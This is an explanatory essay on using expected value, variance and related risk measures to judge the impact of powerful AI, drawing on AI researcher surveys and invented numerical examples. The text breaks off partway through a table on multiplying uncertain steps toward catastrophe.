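# Expected value and variance in the impact of powerful AI

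## Average effect, spread and direction

Powerful AI could bring rapid growth in human flourishing, and it could also end in human extinction. Judging its overall effect in advance means considering a range of possible outcomes, each with some probability. The expected value is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the spread is how far apart they lie. An assessor can infer very little about one from the other, so "AI will probably be good on balance" and "AI is very risky" can both be true.

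Many AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to be good than bad for humanity but still see some risk of an extremely bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% of probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of the whole sample, put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least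 5% on extremely good ones.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) remark in the earlier preprint of the survey that a single axis from optimism to pessimism cannot represent such answers. Most of the uncertainty they describe is within individual respondents, 64% of whom gave some probability to both extremes. A newer round of the survey, answered in December 2024, is consistent with this. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, the median researcher put 10% on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The same report cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The two figures do not contradict each other, but they cannot be combined into one forecast because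 the Pew respondents were a different group answering about a shorter period.

### Three technologies

The arithmetic is easier to follow with invented cases. Suppose that an assessor can score the effect of a technology in points, where zero means that the world ends up no better and no worse than it would have without the technology. Technology A yields +10 for certain. Technology B yields +100 with probability 0.6 and −125 with probability 0.4. Technology C yields +325 with probability 0.6 and +100 with probability 0.4. Their expected values are:

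- A: 1 × 10 = 10
- B: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−125) = 60 − 50 = 10
- C: 0.6 × 325 + 0.4 × 100 = 195 + 40 = 235

A and B are equally good on average, although B never produces a result of 10. The usual measure of the difference between them is the variance, the average squared distance of outcomes from the expected value. B's good outcome is 90 points above its expected value and its bad outcome is 135 points below, so its variance is 0.6 × 90² + 0.4 × 135² = 4,860 + 7,290 = 12,150. This figure is in squared points, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 110 points. A has only one possible outcome, so its variance and standard deviation are both zero.

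C is B with 225 points added to each outcome, which raises the expected value by 225 points but doesn't change the spread. C's outcomes also lie 90 points above and 135 points below its expected value, with the same probabilities as B's, so its standard deviation is also about 110.

Economists call B a mean-preserving spread of A. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, use the term for a change in a distribution that moves probability from the centre towards both ends and leaves the mean, or expected value, the same. One way to produce such a change is to add noise that averages zero. B is A's certain +10 with noise that adds 90 with probability 0.6 or subtracts 135 with probability 0.4, which averages 54 − 54 = 0. Two assessors who describe the same AI system as A and as B therefore disagree only about the spread of its effects, not the expected effect.

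### Wide spread, doubtful direction, large downside

When people call a technology uncertain or risky, they often conflate a wide spread of possible effects, doubt about whether the technology will help or harm, and the possibility of a very bad outcome.

The direction of an effect is uncertain when there is a substantial probability that it is good on balance and a substantial probability that it is bad on balance. B's direction is uncertain, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, whereas C is certain to be good, even though both have the same standard deviation. A government that adopts C doesn't know whether it will gain 100 points or 325, which may matter a good deal for its plans, but it does know that it will be better off with C than without it. The standard deviation doesn't reflect this difference between B and C because it measures distance from the mean, not from zero.

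Direction, by contrast, depends entirely on where zero is set. Suppose the world would have gained 225 points without C. Measured against that baseline, C's outcomes become +100 and −125, the same as B's.

The direction of an effect can also be uncertain when the stakes are very small. A technology that yields +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4 is as likely as B to do harm, but its standard deviation is only about 2.4, so few people would bother to assess it.

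A technology can also have a large downside when there is almost no doubt about its direction. In the rare-disaster case, for example, a technology yields +20 with probability 0.99 and −980 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 19.8 − 9.8 = 10, the same as for A and B. Its standard deviation is about 99, a little below B's, but its worst outcome is almost eight times as bad as B's. A researcher who puts 5% on extinction and nearly all the rest on good outcomes has a view of AI closer to the rare-disaster case than to B, so "deeply uncertain whether AI will be good or bad" describes that view poorly.

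The word "probably" in "AI will probably be good" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, or that the expected value is positive. Both are true of B. If B's bad outcome were −175 instead of −125, a good outcome would still be 60% likely, but the expected value would be 60 − 70 = −10. In the rare-disaster case, a loss of 2,980 instead of 980 would also reduce the expected value to −10, while the chance of a good outcome would still be 99%.

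The survey by Grace and colleagues therefore gives limited information about averages. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Whether they also expect a positive effect on average depends on how many points they would assign to flourishing and to extinction, but they were asked only for probabilities.

### Why variance is not a measure of risk

Squaring a distance removes its sign, so a result 90 points better than expected adds as much to the variance as an equally likely result 90 points worse. Reflecting B around its expected value gives outcomes of −80 with probability 0.6 and +145 with probability 0.4. The expected value is still 10 and the variance is still 12,150, but the reflected technology will probably do harm, whereas B will probably do good.

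Two other measures count only harmful outcomes. The probability of loss is the total probability of outcomes below zero. The expected loss is the sum of each harmful outcome's size times its probability. For B, the probability of loss is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.4 × 125 = 50.

| Technology | Expected value | Standard deviation | Probability of loss | Expected loss | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
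| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 10 | about 110 | 0.4 | 50 | −125 |
| C | 235 | about 110 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| B reflected | 10 | about 110 | 0.6 | 48 | −80 |
| Rare disaster | 10 | about 99 | 0.01 | 9.8 | −980 |

Expected loss is a better guide to danger than variance, but it doesn't account for whether the world could recover. The rare disaster's expected loss is only a fifth of B's, but anyone who thinks the world could recover from −125 and not from −980 would still have reason to fear the disaster.

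So which of the two is riskier? The paper by Rothschild and Stiglitz gives a precise answer, which is that neither is. They compared four ways of saying that one prospect is riskier than another with the same mean:

1. It has the same distribution as the other prospect plus noise that averages zero.
2. Every risk averter likes it less, or at least no better.
3. It has more weight in the tails, in the sense that a series of mean-preserving spreads leads to it from the other prospect.
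4. It has a greater variance.

A risk averter here is someone with a concave utility function, which roughly means that each further point is worth no more to them than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the first three definitions always agree. The fourth differs because a prospect can have a higher variance without being riskier in the other three senses, although a mean-preserving spread always raises the variance.

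Their proof also gives a test for riskiness that anyone can run by hand. The expected shortfall below a threshold is the average number of points by which outcomes miss it, counting zero for outcomes that reach it. Expected loss is the expected shortfall below zero. If two prospects have equal means, the riskier one is the one whose expected shortfall is at least as large as the other's at every threshold. By this test, B is riskier than A.

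Whether B has a larger expected shortfall than the rare disaster depends on the threshold. Below zero, B's expected shortfall is 50 and the rare disaster's is 9.8. Below −125, B's is zero and the rare disaster's is 0.01 × 855 = 8.55. Someone who ignores gains and minds every point of loss equally will therefore prefer the rare disaster, while someone who can absorb a loss of up to 125 points and minds only the excess will prefer B. Both count as risk-averse, and they will disagree even if they accept the same probabilities.

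Ranking by variance would favour the rare disaster over B, since its variance is 99 and B's is 110. Variance can be used to rank any two prospects with the same mean, including pairs like this one on which cautious people reasonably differ. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking by variance always agrees with expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic. The economist James Tobin had defended the use of mean and variance for restricted families of distributions, and Rothschild and Stiglitz accept his proof for distributions that differ only in where they are centred and how far they are stretched. His defence does not cover B and the rare disaster, which differ in shape, or a comparison between a forecast of moderate harm at near-even odds and a forecast of extinction at 5%.

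In *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the original paper, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in one step of the theorem's proof. The original conclusions all still hold. In *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Abe (2024) gives a more direct construction of the series of spreads for simple lotteries, which include all the technologies above.

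### Two ways in which spread can matter

Spread matters in itself to people who are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a surer prospect to a more spread-out one with the same expected value, and so choose A over B. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either, as long as the choice is simply to accept one or the other as it is.

Even that second person may care about spread, because study or action may change the result. If research could show in advance which of B's two outcomes would occur, people could adopt B only in the good case (the value of information). If somebody could shift B's odds, each percentage point of probability moved from the bad outcome to the good one would add 2.25 points to the expected value (leverage). A offers neither opportunity because its outcome is a certain +10.

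The research group AI Impacts presents an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that even someone very unsure how advanced AI will turn out can expect its impact to be large, and so may find it very valuable to investigate how to direct that impact. It also cites another researcher, Ben Garfinkel, for the condition that there must be feasible ways to improve the long-term effects. He doubts that there were any for the industrial revolution.

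## Choosing what to measure and against what

The scores for technologies A, B and C were given. Anyone who scores real AI must first decide what counts as "AI", what would happen without it, how far ahead to look and whose lives to include. Two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about whether the score is positive or negative if they make these choices differently.

### One system or all of AI

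"AI" can mean one system, a generation of systems or the whole technology. Suppose nine systems have an expected value of +5 points each and a tenth has −35, so AI as a whole has an expected value of +10. A government that could stop only the tenth would raise the total to +45. If the same research leads to all ten, nobody can stop the tenth alone, and the relevant figure is the +10 for the whole.

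People who want to discuss the whole often speak of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A second definition is more detailed and gives three ways to qualify:

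- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition.
- They could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly what human workers cost.
- A technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

Both definitions set a minimum size for the change but leave its direction open, so a cure for ageing and a permanent police state could each qualify. A later note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, only clarifies how extremely large the change would have to be. Evidence that transformative AI is coming is therefore a reason to expect a wide spread of effects, but it doesn't indicate whether the average effect is positive.

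The definitions measure how much changes, so they don't establish how widely the value of outcomes could vary either. An upheaval as great as the industrial revolution could bring gains and losses that nearly cancel.

Transformative AI is also a broader category than the HLMI in the survey by Grace and colleagues. AI could transform the world through a few domains, such as scientific research, while remaining worse than people at most other work. The 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad were asked about machines that do everything better than people, so their answers may not apply to a world transformed by AI surveillance alone.

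Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found "comparable to the industrial revolution" too vague and proposed three levels. All three require a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI does the same, but the change is extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this third level, so a forecast about "transformative AI" may refer to either the second or the third.

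These levels also don't indicate whether a change is good or bad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" to mean that a society can hardly leave a path once it has taken it, and they explicitly don't judge whether the path is good. Irreversibility still matters to an assessor because nobody can correct a bad result afterwards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology clearly caused a change as large as the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, which is a reason to be wary of adding up AI's effects one system at a time.

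### Never, later or built by someone else

The scores in the three invented cases compare a world that has the technology with one that never gets it. Few real decisions involve that comparison. A government considering a pause is comparing AI now with AI later, and a company may be comparing its own system with a competitor's.

Take B, which yields +100 with probability 0.6 and −125 with probability 0.4 if a company builds it now. Suppose that ten more years of safety research would cut the probability of the bad outcome to 0.3, and that the wait would cost 5 points in lost benefits, whichever outcome followed. Suppose also that if the company holds back, a less careful rival will build B at once, with a 0.5 probability of the bad outcome. Scored against a world without AI, the alternatives are worth:

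- No AI ever: 0
- AI ten years later: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 125 − 5 = 27.5
- AI built by the rival: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 125 = −12.5

B's own expected value is 10 throughout. Subtracting each alternative from it gives the effect of building B now.

| Baseline | Expected value of the baseline | Effect of building B now |
|---|---|---|
| No AI ever | 0 | +10 |
| AI ten years later | 27.5 | −17.5 |
| AI built by the rival | −12.5 | +22.5 |

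A campaigner for a pause and the company's chief executive could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether building B is good for the world, because they expect different things to happen if the company stops. The size of the safety gain matters much less to their disagreement. Each percentage point of probability moved to the good outcome adds 2.25 points of expected value, so the delay is worthwhile if it moves more than about 2.2 percentage points.

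The rival baseline is easy to misuse. If two companies each believe the other is less careful, each will conclude that its own system improves matters by 22.5 points. Both may be sincere, and the world may still be better off if both wait. The rival baseline applies to one company's choice, so a regulator who can restrain both companies needs a different one.

Changing the baseline also changes the spread, which can't be worked out from the averages alone. Suppose the same underlying facts decide how B turns out whether it is built now or in ten years. In 60% of cases it goes well either way, in 30% it goes badly either way, and in 10% it goes badly if built now but well after ten more years of research. Building now instead of waiting gains 5 points in 90% of cases and loses 220 in the other 10%. The average is still −17.5, with a standard deviation of 67.5. If the two outcomes were independent,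 the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 151. So B looks close to a coin toss when the alternative is no AI, and more like the rare disaster when the alternative is waiting.

The world without AI is also uncertain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing a dangerous AI venture with a "risk-free baseline". He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that other technologies pose existential risks that he expects to grow. An assessor who uses today's world as the baseline, instead of the world as it would become without AI, leaves out these deaths and risks.

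### How far ahead, and for whom

The choice of time horizon alone can determine whether an expected value is positive or negative. Suppose an AI system adds one point of value a year for thirty years and then has a 10% chance of causing a 500-point disaster. Its expected value is +20 over twenty years and 30 − 50 = −20 over forty.

Whose interests count can matter even more. In Bostrom's simplest model, which considers only people alive today, they live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if a successful superintelligence reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone at once with probability *x*, the launch raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. This limit is high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only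 20 years, the limit would be one third.

The answer can change if we count everyone who might ever live. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of a long future without superintelligence, and that this future would be equally valuable with or without it. Launching is then good only if the risk is below 20%. At a risk of 50%, launching is still good if we count only existing people, whose average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 700, but bad if we count everyone who might ever live, because the chance of a long human future falls from 80% to 50%.

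Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes all future people to later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related and more worrying conclusion that actors who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. By contrast, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens. Since an enormous number of people could live in the future, effects on them will often dominate the total.

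The total also depends on whether animals and possible digital minds count. If B's good outcome is worth +100 to people but expands farming, which is worth −80 to animals, then counting animals lowers the outcome's score to +20 and B's expected value to 12 − 50 = −38.

An assessor also has to choose how to weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose B's good outcome adds 200 points of happiness and 100 of suffering, and its bad outcome is extinction, which removes 250 points of happiness and 125 of suffering. With equal weights, these come to +100 and −125, the usual scores. If suffering counts double, both come to zero. If it counts triple, the good outcome becomes −100, extinction becomes +125, and B's expected value is −60 + 50 = −10. Few people would accept that extinction is an improvement, and many moral views condemn it on grounds other than the total of happiness and suffering. But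 a person who adds up totals needs to state the weight, because the size and sign of extinction's score depend on it.

### Is the long-run future good on average?

If AI causes extinction, the loss includes everything humanity's future would have contained. Whether that loss is vast depends on whether the future would have been good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, uses the term "astronomical value thesis" for two claims that much writing on existential risk assumes, namely that the expected net value of the long-term future is very large and that it is positive. A large expected population supports the first claim but not the second.

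The philosopher William MacAskill defends the second in *What We Owe the Future*, which he discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022). He accepts that the worst possible futures are worse than the best ones are good, but he thinks the best are much more likely. The forum post *trish's shortform* summarises his main reason, which is that some people systematically pursue what is good, while hardly anyone systematically pursues what is bad. Great harm is usually a by-product of some other aim, so a civilisation with more power over its circumstances should be able to reduce it.

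This argument needs the asymmetry to be large. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, the best has to be more than ten times as likely for the expected value to be positive. Harmful by-products can also be enormous, as they are in animal farming if the animals' welfare counts. An essay by the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with the moral treatment of animals and digital minds, lists six arguments for a positive expected value of human expansion and six for a negative one. Four arguments on each side have a direct counterpart on the other, such as historical progress and historical harms, or value through intent and disvalue through intent.

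Agnostics doubt that anyone can predict the sign. *Axiological Cluelessness* grants, for the sake of argument, that welfare and morals have improved so far, but denies that this supports a projection over millions of years, citing the poor record of much shorter forecasts. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, whereas estimates of the future's value assume good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. The motives MacAskill relies on may not last that long, since people who can redesign their own minds may come to want quite different things.

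The preprint distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. Weak axiological cluelessness means enough ignorance about the future's value that decisions should allow for it. Strong axiological cluelessness means total ignorance, from which the preprint infers that good and bad futures of any given size are equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future then falls from a figure like 10²⁸ to zero. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile because it saves the people alive at the time, but the preprint finds it less cost-effective than some global health charities. (This ignorance concerns the value of the future, whereas cluelessness in the usual sense concerns the total effects of an action.)

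The step from "nobody can forecast this" to "the odds are exactly even" is the weakest part of the argument. Failure to predict economic growth ten years ahead is evidence against detailed forecasts, but not evidence that a general tendency, such as people preferring happiness to misery, has no effect. Even a little confidence in an optimistic model also breaks the exact symmetry. Someone who gives 99% to total ignorance and 1% to a model in which the future is worth 10²⁸ should expect a value of 10²⁶, which is still astronomical. An agnostic can answer that an equally pessimistic model also deserves 1%, so the two cancel. The dispute therefore depends on whether one side keeps any small advantage once both kinds of model are included. MacAskill's asymmetry does seem to give the optimists one, although a person who puts enough extra weight on extreme suffering could accept the asymmetry and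 still get a negative total.

### Does the average exist?

So far there has always been an average to argue about. For some distributions there is none, even though every possible outcome is finite.

Suppose the value of the future depends on how many times civilisation doubles in size. It doubles once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, three times with probability 1/8, and so on. Life in that civilisation is equally likely to be good or bad. The future is therefore worth +2 or −2 after one doubling, +4 or −4 after two, and +8 or −8 after three.

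The good outcome with one doubling has probability 1/4, so it adds 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 to the expected value. The good outcome with two doublings adds 1/8 × 4 = 1/2. Every further doubling adds another 1/2 on the good side and subtracts 1/2 on the bad side. The gains therefore add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. The running total keeps returning to zero if you pair each gain with the loss of the same size, but it grows forever if you count two gains for every loss, and there is no better reason to use one order than the other.

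The problem arises because the probabilities shrink too slowly. If they fell to a quarter of their previous value, instead of a half, each time the size of the outcome doubled, each outcome's contribution to the average would shrink too, and the average would be well defined and equal to zero. Distributions in which extreme outcomes remain this probable are called heavy-tailed.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for humanity's future. The model in the 2022 working paper of the same title starts at a time so distant that nobody has specific evidence about what happens after it. If people survive until then, they may live in clusters, such as groups of planets, too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Each cluster sometimes founds a new one and sometimes dies out, and founding is at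 least as likely as dying out. Total value is proportional to the combined number of years the clusters last, and may be positive or negative because life in them may be good or bad.

The result resembles what Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a large value falls roughly as the value to the power −1.5. That is too slow for an average to exist, which would require the density to fall faster than the value to the power −2.

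Wilkinson's argument holds even if this model is unlikely. Mixing the Aquila game into any other forecast, at any probability above zero, leaves the whole forecast without an average, even for someone who is 99.9% sure that the model is wrong. This also answers the objections that physics may forbid endless growth and that some disaster may strike every cluster at once, because nobody knows that either is true. A third objection is that good lives are more likely than bad ones, but that only makes the distribution lopsided, and both tails are still too heavy for it to have an average.

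If Wilkinson is right, someone who ranks options only by expected total value cannot rank any of them. Saving a child's life would be no better than doing nothing, and two breakfast cereals with identical long-run prospects would not count as equally good. Wilkinson regards this as absurd and considers several ways to avoid the conclusion.

One option is to be sensitive to risk, so that each further point counts for less as gains or losses become extreme. In the doubling example, taking the square root of each value is enough to make the sum converge. The Aquila game needs a slightly stronger adjustment, such as a cube root. The working paper suggests a square root there too, but the contributions then fall only as 1/*v*, where *v* is the size of the outcome, so their sum still grows without limit. Wilkinson objects that this approach adopts an attitude to risk only because it makes the sums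 converge, when there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality. The attitude is also odd, because it is cautious about large gains but willing to gamble over large losses.

Other proposals keep risk neutrality but change how options are compared. Relative Expectation Theory matches the worst outcome of one option with the worst of another, the median with the median, and so on, then averages the differences. This works for saving a child, which improves every outcome by the same amount, but fails when an action changes the probability of extinction.

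Principal Value Theory averages only the outcomes within some size cutoff in either direction, then lets the cutoff grow. For the Aquila game, the answer depends on where zero is, so a different baseline could change the ranking of the same two options. The theory therefore does not rank options in such cases. Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, removes the dependence on zero by cutting off an equal probability at each end instead of an equal size. It can rank the options in all of the paper's test cases.

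But then, if the future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad, any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, is infinitely better than any fixed benefit to people today. If the future is slightly more likely to be bad, any such reduction is infinitely worse. Wilkinson accepts this implication of risk neutrality, but others may take it as a reason to give up risk neutrality. It also makes the dispute between MacAskill and the agnostics even more important.

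An assessor can also cap the count at some date or size, which ignores any lives beyond it. This restores an average, but the cap may determine the answer. If good lives have a probability of 0.6 in the doubling example, each doubling adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Counting only the first ten doublings gives an expected value of 2, and counting a hundred gives 20. Anyone who reports such a figure should state the cap and how the figure changes with it.

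## Estimating the range of outcomes from surveys and forecasts

B's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 were part of its definition. Real AI has no series of past cases from which to calculate such figures, so assessors mostly rely on the opinions of AI researchers, forecasters and people who study AI risk. These groups have answered quite different questions, and the usual summaries of their answers omit most of the information about spread.

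### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, and it covered two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Grace and colleagues explain that most questions go to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short, and that different subsets often get different wordings of the same question so that AI Impacts can measure the effect of the wording.

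The latest survey results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

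The 2023 mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So the mean rose by only about two percentage points in the year the median doubled. Expected value depends on the mean, so the change matters much less to an assessor than the doubled median suggests.

Respondents' concerns are a poor guide to these probabilities. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can worry mostly about deepfakes and still give extinction a probability high enough to dominate the expected value. In the rare-disaster case, a 1% chance of −980 cuts the expected value from 19.8 to 10.

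The HLMI question described earlier covers the whole range of outcomes, while a question about extinction covers only one end. Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact. The table gives the median answers from 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the answers of 2,704 respondents from 2023, reported in the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

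| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The medians are more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2016, but the 2023 survey had about eight times as many respondents and drew on more venues, so some of the change may come from who answered. The medians also can't serve as a forecast, because they add up to only 80% in 2016 and 75% in 2023. The means add up to 100% because each person's answers do.

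### From answers to an average

Calculating an expected value from the 2023 means requires a score for each of the five outcomes. AI Impacts didn't ask for scores, so this section uses illustrative scores of +2 (extremely good), +1, 0, −1, and −2 (extremely bad).

- Expected value: 0.23 × 2 + 0.29 × 1 + 0.21 × 0 − 0.18 × 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.39
- Average squared score: 0.23 × 4 + 0.29 × 1 + 0.21 × 0 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.75
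- Variance: 1.75 − 0.39² ≈ 1.60
- Standard deviation: √1.60 ≈ 1.26

(The average squared score minus the square of the expected value is always equal to the variance, and is quicker to calculate.)

With these scores, the average researcher's forecast is mildly positive, with a standard deviation more than three times the expected value. But evenly spaced scores make extinction only twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad", which few people would accept. The other four outcomes contribute 0.57 to the expected value, so the expected value turns negative if "extremely bad" scores below about −6.3. At −10, the expected value is −0.33 and the standard deviation is 3.2.

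The best outcome may deserve a more extreme score too. If "extremely good" scores +10 instead of +2, the total is negative only if the worst outcome scores below about −27. As both extremes grow, the middle three outcomes matter less, and the sign of the total increasingly depends on whether the worst outcome is more than 23/9, or about 2.6, times as bad as the best one is good. The survey contains no information about how bad the worst outcome is relative to how good the best one is, which depends on the choices about whose lives count and for how long.

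Giving each category one score also understates the spread. The example given for "extremely bad" is extinction, but one respondent might also include permanent dictatorship or a disaster that kills a billion people, while another might count the dictatorship as "on balance bad". The averages combine these answers as if everyone had drawn the boundaries in the same places.

### Uncertain people and divided people

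The standard deviation of 1.26 describes the forecast obtained by averaging everyone's probabilities, so it can reflect both uncertainty within each respondent's forecast and disagreement between respondents. If every respondent had given exactly 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9%, they would all be uncertain but would agree with each other. The standard deviation would be the same if 23% of them were sure of an extremely good outcome, 29% were sure of a good one, and so on, but then all of the spread would come from disagreement.

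The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average of the variances within each person's forecast + variance between people's expected values

For example, three groups of assessors each give Technology B's good outcome, worth +100, an average probability of 0.6. In the first group, everyone says 0.6. In the second, half say 0.8 and half say 0.4, so their expected values are 55 and −35 respectively. In the third, 60% are certain of the good outcome and 40% are certain of the bad one.

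| Group | Variance within forecasts | Variance between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.6 | 12,150 | 0 | 12,150 |
| Half say 0.8, half 0.4 | 10,125 | 2,025 | 12,150 |
| 60% certain of good, 40% of bad | 0 | 12,150 | 12,150 |

In the second group, half the people think B is good on average and half think it is bad, with expected values 45 points above and below the group's average of 10. This disagreement contributes 45² = 2,025 to the variance, only a sixth of the total. People can therefore seem sharply divided even when they share most of the uncertainty.

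The AI researchers are probably closest to the second group. They disagree, but most gave some probability to both extremes. AI Impacts' chart of 800 randomly selected answers to the HLMI question, with one bar per person, shows both kinds of variation. Calculating the exact split would require the individual answers and a choice of scores.

If most of the variance comes from disagreement between experts, some of them may have evidence or arguments that would persuade the others, so it could be worth bringing them together. If most of it comes from uncertainty within each expert's forecast, the experts have little more to tell each other, and reducing it requires new evidence.

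Reporting only the average score, +0.39, hides both components, and adding a margin of error doesn't reveal them. With 2,704 respondents, the standard error of the average score is at most 1.26 / √2,704, or about 0.024. The survey therefore measures its respondents' average opinion very precisely, but this doesn't make the outcome any less uncertain. Grace and colleagues similarly note that the confidence interval for their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

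It is better to report a range of dates for full automation than a single median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows that the date is very uncertain, but it still combines each respondent's own uncertainty with disagreement between respondents.

Polls that allow only one answer measure disagreement among respondents, but not how uncertain each respondent is. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in which 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative, and 9.7% extremely negative. The last figure is close to the 9% for "extremely bad" in the AI Impacts survey, but it is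 a share of people, while the 9% is an average probability. A researcher who thinks a good outcome 60% likely and one who thinks it 99% likely would probably both have given a positive answer in the Cybernews poll.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this expected share as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected the wording, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist should answer 23% if they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but also if they expect the panel to be unanimous and see a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid".

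### Agreement on risk, disagreement on pace

People who share a forecast can still disagree about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption excludes scenarios in which a careless rival builds AI while others hold back. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

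As in the earlier example of delaying B, the value of waiting depends on how much safer it makes AI. Two researchers could put the same probability on disaster today and choose opposite answers because one thinks a delay would do more for safety. The answers therefore don't show that a third of researchers are optimists and a third are pessimists. More safety research had much wider support than any pace, with 72% in favour.

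### Multiplying uncertain steps

An assessor can divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities instead of asking directly for the overall probability. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, using six conditions that must all hold. Froolow's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) objected to using a single number for each step. It took a range of values for each step from survey answers and repeatedly multiplied random draws from those ranges. Most results were low, but a few were very high. The essay concluded that the risk was lower than the usual calculation suggests.

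A smaller example shows how much of this follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires four conditions, and the true probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds. The best single estimate for each is 0.5, and multiplying four of these gives 0.0625, or 6.25%. If the four conditions vary independently, the full distribution looks like this:

| Conditions with probability 0.9 | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
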